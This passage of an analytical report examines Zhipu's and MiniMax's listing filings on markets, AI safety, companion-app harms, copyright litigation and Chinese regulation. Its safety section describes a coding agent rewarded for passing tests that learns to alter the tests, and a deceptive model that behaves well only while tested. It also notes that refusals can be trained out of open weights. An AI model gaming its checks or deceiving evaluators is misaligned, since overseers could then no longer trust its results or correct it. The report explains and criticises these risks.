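Zhipu's argument about independence matters less in this new business. It applied best to large Chinese organisations deciding whose system to build into their operations. A programmer who buys tokens online can change supplier in an afternoon, and will probably compare quality and price before asking whether the supplier belongs to a technology giant. Zhipu still sells to large organisations, including public bodies, but they now account for a smaller share of its revenue.

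MiniMax's emphasis on low prices has held up better. In August 2026, The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* linked the company's growth to demand for cheaper models from Chinese developers. MiniMax also promised that month to keep extending what it calls the "performance-cost frontier". It wants to make a model good enough for difficult work and then make it cheaper to run. But low prices do not distinguish MiniMax from its closest competitors. The Standard names DeepSeek as another supplier with the same appeal, and by August Zhipu was also selling a much cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

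The companies' technical rankings changed just as quickly. MiniMax-M2 led the open models on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in October 2025. By February 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5 was the leading open model from a Chinese company, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert adds that every four to six months, a new open model revives talk of catching up with the best closed ones. A first-place ranking in a prospectus can therefore be out of date before the company publishes its next accounts.

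## What the filings say about AI safety and misalignment

In a risk factor on "inherent safety risks" (pages 72 and 73 of the draft filing), MiniMax warns investors that advanced AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. It also describes the race to release new models as a danger. Zhipu does not warn of misalignment in its risk factors on AGI and on misuse. It writes about catastrophe in the chapter on its business, where it also presents safety as one of its strengths.

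### Four kinds of misuse and one other danger

MiniMax lists five specific risks, four of which are ways people might misuse AI. Fraudsters could forge documents or impersonate someone in a fake video. Propagandists could spread realistic false news. Others could create synthetic identities or manipulate personal data, and hackers could write convincing phishing messages or get around security measures. MiniMax sells voice, video and language models that could help with several of these, but the risk factor refers only to "AI technologies" in general and does not connect the misuses to the company's own products.

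The fifth risk is "safety and alignment challenges", which MiniMax expects to grow as AI becomes more capable. The system itself can cause harm, even if everyone uses it as intended. After a passage on self-harm and emotional dependence, MiniMax writes in a single paragraph that AI models may behave in unintended ways, pursue goals that conflict with the interests of users or society, or fail in high-stakes or unfamiliar situations. MiniMax does not explain how any of this would happen, but AI researchers know the mechanisms well.

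Misaligned goals can arise because developers cannot write a goal directly into a model. Instead, they reward it for results they can measure, and the measure is never exactly what they want. For example, a developer might reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent can earn that reward by writing a correct program or by altering the tests. If it happens to alter the tests, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, although nobody told it to cheat. The example is relevant to MiniMax's business because its M2 model writes code.

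The interests of users and society can also conflict. For example, a model that helps someone write a blackmail letter serves the user but harms others. The developer has to decide when to put society first, and MiniMax does not say in this passage how it would decide.

Failure in unfamiliar situations is a different problem from a misaligned goal. An agent that has booked thousands of flights may do something absurd on the day an airline collapses, because its training included nothing similar. Wider training and testing should reduce such failures, but they are less certain to help with a misaligned goal, since a more capable system may pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

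### Planning, deception and competition

MiniMax warns that advanced systems could develop abilities their developers did not anticipate, "such as strategic planning or deception". Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger model will improve at predicting text, but they are much worse at forecasting which new skills it will have.

Planning is an odd example for MiniMax to choose, because agents need to plan to be useful, and the first sentence of its summary lists planning among the abilities it is trying to build. The concern is a system that plans towards a goal nobody chose and deceives people along the way. Unlike hallucination, this deception would serve a purpose. It would also undermine a developer's safety tests, since a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them. MiniMax does not discuss this consequence, although it runs its own safety checks before releasing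 a model.

MiniMax adds that rapid progress may make these risks worse. One reason is competitive pressure, which gives a developer that fears losing customers an incentive to cut testing short. Another is that other companies may deploy untrustworthy systems, and the public or regulators may then blame the whole industry. MiniMax describes the competitive pressure in general terms here, but in a separate risk factor about software defects, it admits that some flaws may become apparent only after users have an update, "especially when we launch updates under a tight schedule". Zhipu and MiniMax released open flagship models a week apart in April 2026. The short gap shows how little time a developer could spend on extra tests before a rival moved ahead, though it doesn't show that either company skipped any.

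MiniMax says a deceptive model could damage its reputation, attract scrutiny from regulators and reduce users' trust. Risk factors are about harm to the company, so we can learn little from this narrow list about how seriously MiniMax's managers take harm to other people. The lack of detail about a response is more informative. In this passage, MiniMax does not mention an alignment team, a test for deception or a budget for either.

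ChinaTalk does not mention the misalignment warning in MiniMax's prospectus, which is more explicit than Zhipu's about what AI systems themselves might do. It says MiniMax acknowledges some legal risk from companion apps, but otherwise calls the company's attitude to emotional ties with AI "sunny". It describes Zhipu, by contrast, as trying to stand out as the one major Chinese developer that cares deeply about safety as other countries understand it.

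### How much of the warning is standard text?

Much of the language around the misalignment paragraph is standard. MiniMax's safety risk factor opens with a warning about "inappropriate, abusive or premature usage" of AI, and Zhipu uses the same phrase. A third AI company's Hong Kong draft has a very similar passage, which begins "Similar to many disruptive innovations". That company and MiniMax both warn that faulty AI output could cause "competitive harm, potential legal liability, and ethical or reputational harm". Microsoft used close variants of these sentences in its 2018 annual report, so lawyers have evidently been copying and adapting them for years.

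Zhipu's risk factor on misuse has nothing like MiniMax's paragraph on misaligned goals and deception, so MiniMax or its advisers chose to include it. An engineer who worries about such systems may have asked for it, or a lawyer may have read about deceptive AI and decided to cover the possibility. The general wording ("advanced AI systems could develop…") fits the second explanation a little better, since an engineer would probably have given an example from MiniMax's own models. Either way, the paragraph shows that by late 2025 the people drafting a Chinese company's prospectus considered misalignment a respectable risk to warn investors about.

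### Catastrophe in Zhipu's business chapter

Zhipu writes that machines that emulate human intelligence carry profound risks, and that mishandled AI could lead to "grave harm, even catastrophe". It concedes that AI will raise questions the company cannot yet answer, and promises to admit its mistakes and correct them. This is unusually candid for a chapter meant mainly to make the business attractive.

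Zhipu's warning is graver than MiniMax's but vaguer. In the phrase about wrong handling, Zhipu places the fault with people, and its main concern is that AI will enter every part of private life and affect the culture of every community. Zhipu does not describe a system that pursues its own goal, which is surprising for a company whose roadmap ends in machine consciousness.

Zhipu calls safety its fundamental priority and sorts its measures into three levels. At the model level, it promises to reduce hallucinations and bias, and to prevent offensive or unethical output. At the personal level, the measures are meant to protect sensitive information, and to protect people from AI manipulation that could harm their mental health. At what it calls the sovereign level, Zhipu wants to work with governments, industries and international organisations on shared rules.

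Zhipu also pledges "predictable, controlled AI behaviors under all conditions" in its business chapter. No developer can guarantee that with present methods. Zhipu is much more cautious in its risk factors, where it says it cannot assure investors that its measures against misuse will always work. The chapters differ because Zhipu also uses safety as a selling point in the business chapter. It sells to public bodies and takes part in national AI projects in Southeast Asia. Governments have good reason to ask about safety when choosing a foreign supplier, and Zhipu credits its expansion abroad partly to the safety of its models.

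### How Zhipu trains a model to behave

The most concrete safety material in Zhipu's prospectus is its description of training. After a model has learned to predict text, Zhipu trains it on human-written instructions and responses. Human reviewers then rate the model's answers for safety, accuracy, usefulness and relevance. Zhipu uses these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how reviewers would rate an answer. It then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

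To adjust the main model, Zhipu uses a method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each change. In its standard form, PPO tries to maximise the average of this quantity:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the probability the new version of the model gives a piece of text, divided by the probability the old version gave it. A measures how much better or worse the text scored than expected. The "clip" function keeps r between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, the model gains nothing extra from making a good piece of text over 20% more likely than the old version did.

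Zhipu says PPO prevents abrupt changes and makes progress more reliable, but PPO does not check whether the reward is right. If reviewers tend to prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident, even when it is wrong. The same gap between what is rewarded and what is intended can produce the misaligned goals MiniMax warns about. Zhipu does not discuss this possible failure in its account of the method.

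Zhipu also tests its models with adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour. It releases new versions to a small group of users first, and monitors errors and how often its safety measures are triggered. These practices are sensible, but Zhipu describes them without giving any results.

Zhipu cites a hallucination rate of 1.3% for GLM-4-9B, a small model from 2024, as evidence that its products are secure. The test checks whether a model adds unsupported claims when it summarises a document. A low rate is useful to a bank that wants accurate summaries, but the test does not measure whether the model would help a criminal with a task such as breaking into a bank.

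### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu's main claim to international standing on safety is that it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists three outcomes that signatories are expected to achieve. In Zhipu's summary, companies should identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models, be accountable for developing them safely, and be suitably open with outsiders about how they do so.

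The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that 16 companies had agreed to share how they assess risks, including which risks they consider "intolerable". They also agreed not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below that level, so each company needs to decide in advance what would make it stop. They promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking them.

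In its prospectus, Zhipu says it was the only Chinese AI company to sign the commitments alongside its international peers, and ChinaTalk repeats the claim. That is true of the 16 companies that signed at the summit, but before Zhipu filed in December 2025, the British government added four more to its list, including two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. Investors comparing Zhipu and MiniMax could easily have concluded from Zhipu's claim that MiniMax had not signed, and MiniMax's safety risk factor does not mention the commitments.

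A signature also matters less than what a company does afterwards. In 2025 METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published the kind of safety framework promised in Seoul. Zhipu and MiniMax had both signed, but neither was among the twelve.

### Committees, filters and a "Blue Team"

After the listing, Zhipu described its safety practice more fully in its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), which covers 2025. A Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee must approve models before development and again before launch. Written procedures cover later updates and the retirement of old models. A second committee oversees information security, data security and personal information. Zhipu also has a three-tier emergency plan for security incidents and says it holds regular drills.

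Zhipu has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Before awarding it, auditors check how an organisation manages AI, for example whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibilities. The certificate is useful evidence that Zhipu has working procedures, but it does not show that any particular GLM model is safe.

Most of the safeguards in the report's section on ethics control what a model says. Zhipu removes inappropriate content and personal information from training data, gives more weight to mainstream media and has its data labellers follow official Chinese values. Once a service is running, software runs several checks on all of its output, including one against a list of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, and people review selected cases. The model refuses some requests. A "Blue Team" stages attacks on these defences, and Zhipu updates the list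 and its security policies.

Such filters can catch a forbidden phrase or a request for help with a crime. They are much less suited to the dangers described in MiniMax's paragraph on misalignment, because a coding agent can secretly alter its tests without producing any sensitive words.

| Seoul outcome | What Zhipu reports for 2025 | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and manage risks | Ethics review before development and launch; attacks by the Blue Team | The dangers Zhipu tests for, the results, and the limits that would stop a release |
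| Accountability | Two committees and written procedures | Who sits on the ethics committee, and how often it has rejected or delayed a model |
| Transparency | A public report and an ISO certificate | Safety results for individual models |

In the ethics section, Zhipu names two sets of Chinese rules that it follows but does not mention the Seoul commitments it advertised to investors. This suggests that domestic requirements shape its daily work more than those commitments do.

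There is less evidence about MiniMax's practice. The company says it uses government rules to identify prohibited content and restricts what it finds, though it cannot guarantee catching everything. ChinaTalk points out that MiniMax outsources both content moderation and data labelling. Outside labellers may do this work well, but if MiniMax trains its models on their ratings, the contractor's instructions and quality checks affect what the models learn to treat as good behaviour. Investors would then have reason to ask about those instructions and checks.

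### Grades from outsiders

The best-known independent rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. A panel of experts grades developers on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very capable systems. Zhipu received an F in July 2025 and a D that December, about two weeks before it published its draft filing. Meta and xAI also received a D in December, and Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The institute did not grade MiniMax in either edition.

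These grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests carefully but says little will score badly. The institute acknowledged in July that Chinese companies work under government rules and have less of a tradition of publishing their own. A D is therefore weak evidence that Zhipu's models are more dangerous than those of a company with a C, but better evidence about openness, which Zhipu had promised in Seoul. The prospectus presents Zhipu as a leader in safety, and the most prominent outside assessment at the time did not support that.

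In November 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a platform that tests models from leading Chinese and foreign developers without needing their cooperation. The tests cover abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and signs that people could lose control of a system. The tests for loss of control are the most relevant to the danger described in MiniMax's misalignment paragraph. Open models make this work easier because researchers can examine them without asking Zhipu or MiniMax for permission.

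### A high score in cybersecurity

In August 2026 Zhipu reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built from 1,507 real flaws in open-source software. In the main version of the test, an AI agent receives the code from before developers fixed a flaw, along with a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. If Zhipu ran the full set, its system succeeded on about 1,270 of the flaws.

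Defenders need this ability to confirm that a flaw is real before repairing it, but attackers can also use it as the first step towards a break-in. The test is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the agent starts with a description of the flaw. But many organisations take months to install repairs, and during that time attackers can use a published description to locate the flaw. Zhipu concentrates on the defensive and commercial side.

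The score also raises a question that Zhipu promised in Seoul to answer: how capable can a model become before the company should withhold it or add stronger protection? A benchmark result cannot settle this, because it measures what a system can do, not how well its developer prevents misuse. An investor would want to see the limit Zhipu had set and evidence that its safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

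The safeguards in Zhipu's account of 2025 work best when customers use a model through the company's own service, where Zhipu can filter answers, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. Most of Zhipu's revenue now comes from online access, so these safeguards cover more of its business than they used to. But Zhipu has also released flagship models openly, and it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run it without the filters and, with some further training, may be able to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

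MiniMax faces the same difficulty with its open models. Its risk factor on open-source releases covers competitors and licences but does not mention that a user could remove a model's safety training.

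## Companion apps and copyright: harm and liability from consumer products

MiniMax's two main consumer products expose it to different claims. Its companion app, Talkie/Xingye, could harm users, while its video generator, Hailuo AI, has drawn a copyright suit from Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery. Both risks come from the features that attract customers, namely characters that people grow attached to and video that looks like a Hollywood film.

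### A large audience that pays very little

In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie/Xingye had an average of 20 million monthly users, nearly three-quarters of the total across MiniMax's products. It brought in US$18.8 million, or 35.1% of the company's revenue, according to MiniMax's draft summary. Its share had been 63.7% in 2024. The app's revenue rose 39% from the same months of 2024, but Hailuo AI grew much faster.

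This revenue comes to about ten cents a month for each monthly user. A company that earns so little per person can't pay staff to read many conversations, so it must rely mostly on software to detect when a user is in trouble. The app also relies heavily on advertising, and longer conversations give it more chances to show ads, so MiniMax has a financial reason to keep people talking.

MiniMax has also built a language model, M2-her, specially for the app. In its annual report, MiniMax says M2-her makes conversation more natural and personal, and that it ranked first in a test of 100-turn dialogues. Such a test measures how well a character performs over a long conversation, which is different from how it responds to a 14-year-old who talks about suicide.

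### The "Her" forecast and the warning on page 72

The model's name recalls *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI operating system. He discovers that it also loves hundreds of other people, and in the end it leaves him. In a prospectus passage that ChinaTalk quotes, MiniMax looks forward to a "'Her'-style moment" when "everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them" and helps in all aspects of their lives. The company also describes a new generation of internet users as "naturally inclined to interact with AI companions".

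ChinaTalk calls MiniMax's framing of the social risks "hilariously naive" and refers to the Torment Nexus, an internet joke about a technology company that proudly builds what a science fiction novel warned against.

The risk factor on safety is much darker. On page 72 of the draft filing, MiniMax warns that misuse of its products may promote or facilitate "self-harm, suicide or other violent conduct", or create "undue emotional dependence", particularly among minors and other vulnerable people. It notes that users have already sued other AI companies over such harm, and lists the claims it might face itself:

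- negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care;
- wrongful death, which relatives can bring after a user dies;
- product liability, which treats the app itself as defective;
- failure to warn users of a known danger;
- breach of consumer-protection law, for example by misleading users about safety.

MiniMax adds that even an unsuccessful claim could be expensive, take up managers' time and force it to spend more on safety and customer support.

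The best-known case of this kind began in October 2024, when a Florida mother sued the American companion app Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026, in the same week that MiniMax's shares began trading, the companies agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

ChinaTalk's description fits the "Her" passage, since the film's ending makes it a poor choice for an advertisement, but not the filing as a whole. Page 72 evidently reflects close attention to the American lawsuits.

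More seriously, MiniMax never reconciles the two passages. A companion that remembers everything about a lonely person and starts conversations unprompted will be more useful, but also harder to give up. The word "undue" implies that some dependence is acceptable, but the risk factor includes no limit and no way for the company to notice when a user has passed it. The warning is also easy to miss. MiniMax's summary of five of its most significant risks includes copyright claims, but it covers harm to companion users only under the general heading of flaws and inappropriate usage.

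### Two months out of the App Store

In mid-December 2024, before any court had acted against Talkie, Apple removed the app from the App Store in certain jurisdictions, which MiniMax does not name. New users there could not download it for about two months. MiniMax says that Apple gave no reason and that, to the best of its knowledge, the removal was not caused by a product fault or anything illegal.

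During those two months, MiniMax changed some of Talkie's features "to enhance its risk management and user experience". Apple accepted the updated version in mid-February 2025. This sequence suggests that the old features were related to the removal, though MiniMax may have been guessing at what Apple disliked. MiniMax also mentions the removal in its safety risk factor, directly after warning that "adverse user behaviours" could lead app stores to take products down, which suggests that the company had some idea why Apple acted.

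The commercial damage was small. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, or roughly a million over two months. Talkie and Xingye together had gained about 234,000 new users a day in 2024. Downloads and new users aren't quite the same measure, but the loss was probably less than a tenth of normal growth. The app's average monthly audience later rose from 14.7 million in 2024 to 20 million in the first nine months of 2025.

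A longer or wider ban would be more serious, because Apple controls the main way to reach iPhone users and can act without proving anything in court. MiniMax therefore needs to satisfy Apple at least as urgently as it needs to satisfy a judge. A private company may also end up deciding which companion features are too risky, and parents and investors won't necessarily learn which ones.

### Rules written for companions

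Governments have begun to write more specific rules. On 27 December 2025, six days after MiniMax published its draft filing and four days before the date of its prospectus, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued draft measures for "human-like" interactive AI services. The draft covered products that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, a description that closely fits Xingye.

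Under the draft, a provider would have to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The draft would also require a security assessment from any service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. MiniMax doesn't report Xingye's audience separately from Talkie's, but Xingye would exceed the monthly threshold even if it had only 1% of the two apps' combined monthly users.

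The takeover rule would be the hardest to apply at ten cents per user. Even if just one in 10,000 users triggered it each month, an app with 20 million monthly users would have to handle 2,000 such conversations a month, many of them at night. Another provision would stop providers from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. MiniMax tells investors that its growing audience provides "valuable feedback" for improving its products, and some of that feedback might become harder to use.

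The United States is also one of Talkie's biggest markets, along with the Philippines and Mexico, according to Sensor Tower data cited by ChinaTalk. A California law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This makes some cases simpler because the law sets out several steps a company must take, whereas a family suing for negligence has to establish what a careful company would have done.

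### The studios' case against Hailuo AI

MiniMax described lawsuits over companion apps as only a possibility, but it had already been sued over Hailuo AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed a complaint in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* names Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Shrek among the characters that the studios say Hailuo AI offers its users.

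The studios claim both direct and secondary infringement. The direct claim is that MiniMax itself copied and displayed the characters. The secondary claim is that MiniMax is responsible for its users' copying, either because it knowingly contributed to it or because it profited from it and could have controlled it.

MiniMax denies both direct and secondary infringement. It argues that Hailuo AI produces a video only when a user asks for one, so the company lacks the "volitional conduct" that direct infringement requires. On this view, MiniMax is like the owner of a photocopier, and the customer who presses the button makes the copy. MiniMax says the secondary claims fail because Hailuo AI is a general-purpose tool with lawful uses and the company gains no direct financial benefit from any infringement.

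One weakness of the photocopier comparison is that a photocopier adds nothing to the page. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios allege that the videos often contain costumes, backgrounds and other details "beyond what was specified in the prompt". If someone types a few words and gets a complete and accurate Darth Vader, most of the copied detail came from MiniMax's model.

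The studios also allege that MiniMax advertised Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used AI-generated pictures of their superheroes in its advertising on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, and paid Instagram users to promote the service with such pictures. They say MiniMax continued after they sent a letter demanding that it stop.

### What the US$75 million covers

American law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work, instead of proving its actual losses. This is normally between US$750 and US$30,000 per work, but can reach US$150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The complaint lists about 500 registered films and television programmes, so MiniMax calculates its worst case as 500 × US$150,000, or US$75 million. That is about two and a half times its 2024 revenue.

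MiniMax's directors consider this outcome "extremely remote". They expect the number of works to be much lower than 500, because the same character often appears in several registered films without new copyrightable material. The table shows how much the potential liability depends on that number and on wilfulness. The figure of 100 works is only an illustration.

| Award per work | 500 works | 100 works |
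|---|---|---|
| US$750 (ordinary minimum) | US$375,000 | US$75,000 |
| US$30,000 (ordinary maximum) | US$15 million | US$3 million |
| US$150,000 (maximum if wilful) | US$75 million | US$15 million |

MiniMax could afford any of these sums. It had about US$1.05 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2025, before it received its listing proceeds. It stated in its annual report that it had no material contingent liabilities, meaning no significant debts that depended on an uncertain event such as a verdict. This matches the directors' view of the case, but they took that view before the court had ruled on anything important.

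However, the US$75 million worst case covers only the works already in the complaint. The studios could add claims or ask for MiniMax's profits instead, and other rights holders could bring their own suits. MiniMax admits all of this in its risk factors. It also notes that some AI companies have begun to buy licences from rights holders, and that a company with an exclusive licence might sue companies without one.

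An injunction could cost more than damages. The directors think a court would at most order MiniMax to block particular outputs, and that losing the studios' characters would hardly affect Hailuo AI because they do not drive its use or revenue. The alleged advertising counts against that argument, since companies don't usually pay people to promote features they consider unimportant. The banks sponsoring the listing checked the claim partly by examining Hailuo AI's monthly users from June to November 2025. That period covers months before and after the complaint, so the figures could help test the claim, but the summary does not include them.

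Two pages after describing the studios' suit, MiniMax states in the summary that it was "not involved in any IP litigation, arbitration or administrative proceedings", nor had it received any infringement claim "that would have a material adverse effect" on its business. This can be true only if the qualification about material adverse effect applies to the litigation as well as to the claims. An investor who read only the paragraph on intellectual property could easily have concluded that nobody had sued MiniMax.

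### From near-dismissal to a ruling

On 19 December 2025 the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the studios filed it, Bloomberg Government reported. The studios explained that formally delivering the papers to defendants in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months. A dismissal would have given MiniMax some relief just before its share sale, but the studios could have filed the case again.

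In May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the studios' lawsuit. Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology and Nanonoble, MiniMax's affiliates in Shanghai and Singapore, had asked him to dismiss it, according to *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The judge's order reproduced one of the studios' examples, a Hailuo AI image of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO.

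The two companies first argued that an American court had no jurisdiction over them. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge found that the companies' application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough of a connection at this stage of the case.

The companies also argued that the studios had not shown that they owned copyright in the characters, as distinct from the films. The judge replied that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character, and that the studios had identified dozens in their complaint. He accepted that the studios' sample images made it plausible that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". He also accepted that the advertising could amount to encouraging users to infringe.

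At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling therefore let the case continue without finding that MiniMax had infringed anything. It still weakens the directors' description of the claims as "without merit in all material respects". MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the studios plausibly allege "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". The word "intentional" matters for the table above because only wilful infringement can bring US$150,000 per work.

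MiniMax may find more help in a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited secondary liability for internet service providers. The same studios are suing Midjourney, which has cited the decision to try to narrow their case. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' argument that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. If they are right, MiniMax's old advertisements could matter more to its case than its engineers' work.

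### The training data

MiniMax's descriptions of the suit in its summary and risk factors cover only the videos and images that Hailuo AI produces. The claims that survived in May 2026 also include the studios' allegation that MiniMax copied their films to train the model on what the characters look like.

MiniMax warns about training data separately and in general terms. It says its data may include text, video, images and sound "without all required third-party consent", and that a court could order it to pay damages or licence fees, or to remove the data and retrain its models. Retraining would be a much bigger problem than blocking a character such as Darth Vader, because training is already one of MiniMax's largest costs. It is also the only sure way to remove a film from a model, which doesn't store films as separate files that an engineer can delete.

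American judges have sometimes accepted that training AI is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* explains that those cases were about text, and the AI's output did not resemble the works it had learned from. The studios are focusing on outputs that look just like their characters, which makes the fair use defence harder to use. But this focus gives AI companies other arguments, including a safe harbour for platforms whose users infringe copyright. The safe harbour generally protects only platforms that act on complaints, and the studios say MiniMax ignored theirs.

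The focus on outputs may also limit the damages. Bloomberg Government contrasts this focus with a case about how Anthropic acquired books for training, in which a potential liability of more than US$1 trillion led to a US$1.5 billion settlement. At US$150,000 per work, a trillion dollars corresponds to nearly seven million works, while MiniMax's US$75 million is based on an assumed 500. If rights holders could show that MiniMax had taken much of its training data from illegal sources, the number of works could be far higher than the number of famous characters on any list.

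Newer models have the same problem with outputs. VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI systems for copyright violations, tested 15 of them in 2026. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про, reports that every one produced protected characters at least once, even when the user had not named them. This weakens the photocopier argument, but also suggests that MiniMax is far from the only company with this problem.

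MiniMax's H3 model broke VN.ai's "brand safety" standards in 55% of image-to-video tests, for example by placing a famous character in a violent scene. VN.ai sells this kind of checking, so it has an interest in finding violations. VN.ai also found that ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 improved markedly after the studios sent legal demands. MiniMax could presumably make similar changes to its own service, though not to the copies of H3 that other people run.

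### Zhipu's distance from the user

Zhipu is less exposed to such claims because it mostly sells models to organisations and developers. When a recruitment site or a dairy company puts a Zhipu model into its app, that company chooses the chatbot's personality, checks users' ages and handles complaints. An injured user would normally sue the company whose name is on the app. If the model runs on that company's own machines, Zhipu may never see the conversation.

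This arrangement moves some of the risk to customers but doesn't remove it. Nieta, a platform where people create AI characters, is one of the five business clients that ChinaTalk found in Zhipu's prospectus. Zhipu helped it launch a short-video agent that a Chinese analyst called "Sora for anime fans", after OpenAI's video generator. Anime fans are likely to ask for copyrighted characters, as Hailuo AI's users do. If a studio sued Nieta, Nieta might ask Zhipu to cover the cost. MiniMax warns that its own customers could make the same demand.

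A supplier can also be sued. In the Florida case, the judge allowed claims against Google to proceed partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI's product. That theory could apply to a developer whose model powers another company's companion app, although a general-purpose model is a less obvious target than one designed for companion apps, such as M2-her. Zhipu also runs its own public chatbot, Qingyan, and has no business customer to share the blame for any harm that chatbot causes.

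MiniMax's shift towards business customers in 2026 did not reduce its legal exposure proportionately. Its consumer products kept growing, and a family or a film studio can sue over a product even if it accounts for a small share of sales.

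## The Chinese state as regulator, customer and funder

The Chinese government has more immediate power over Zhipu and MiniMax than any plaintiff does. A regulator can order a service to stop without a trial, whereas a family or a film studio has to go to court to force MiniMax to pay damages. Public bodies also buy Zhipu's models, and state-owned investors hold shares in both companies.

### Permission to launch

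The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies put into force in August 2023. MiniMax describes its duties under these rules in its risk factors. A developer must train its models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. The developer is also responsible for what its service produces and must give the public a way to complain.

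A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, which in practice works as a licence. Under the national standard for these assessments, a developer keeps at least 2,000 test questions. The model has to answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The tests cover topics such as subversion, discrimination and privacy, and a model could pass them without anyone checking for the deception MiniMax describes in its misalignment warning.

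Zhipu and MiniMax were both in the first group of developers to receive clearance, at the end of August 2023. MiniMax's launch dates suggest that the rules affected when it released its products. Talkie came out in June 2023 and did not need clearance, because the measures cover services for the public in mainland China. The Chinese version, Xingye, came out in September, within weeks of the clearance.

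| Rule | Main duty | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (August 2023) | Lawful training data, control of illegal output, assessment before a public launch | Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
| Algorithm rules (March 2022) | Filing details of certain algorithms within ten working days of launch | Cyberspace Administration, with other departments | Up to RMB100,000 and suspension of updates |
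| Labelling measures (September 2025) | Visible labels on AI-made content and hidden ones in the file | Cyberspace Administration, with the industry, police and broadcasting authorities | Penalties under other laws |
| Personal Information Protection Law (November 2021) | Consent or another legal ground for using personal data | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Up to RMB50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue |
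| Data Security Law (September 2021) and Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Protecting data and networks, removing banned content | Several, including the police | Up to RMB10 million and closure in the worst cases |

The heaviest fines Zhipu faces come from general laws on data, so the number of AI regulations named in its filing (six, according to press reports) is a poor measure of its obligations. A fine of RMB50 million would have equalled 16% of its 2024 revenue, and suspension could cost far more. MiniMax warns that authorities may make it withdraw features or whole products because of what users generate. It could also share liability with a user who infringes someone's rights if it knew, or should have known, about the infringement and did nothing.

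On labels, MiniMax says only that some outputs "may feature our proprietary watermarks". The measures require more for users in China, although a provider may omit the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content.

Zhipu's main business in 2025 faced lighter regulation because the Interim Measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a bank that runs a GLM model only for its own staff. The Measures applied to Zhipu's public chatbot, Qingyan.

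### What a prospectus may say about China

Since 31 March 2023, companies that do most of their business in China have had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) when they list abroad. Hong Kong counts as abroad, and the rule applies even to companies incorporated outside China. Fines for breaking it range from RMB1 million to RMB10 million. MiniMax also warns that officials could limit its operations in China, restrict the dividends it pays abroad, or delay the transfer of share sale proceeds into the country.

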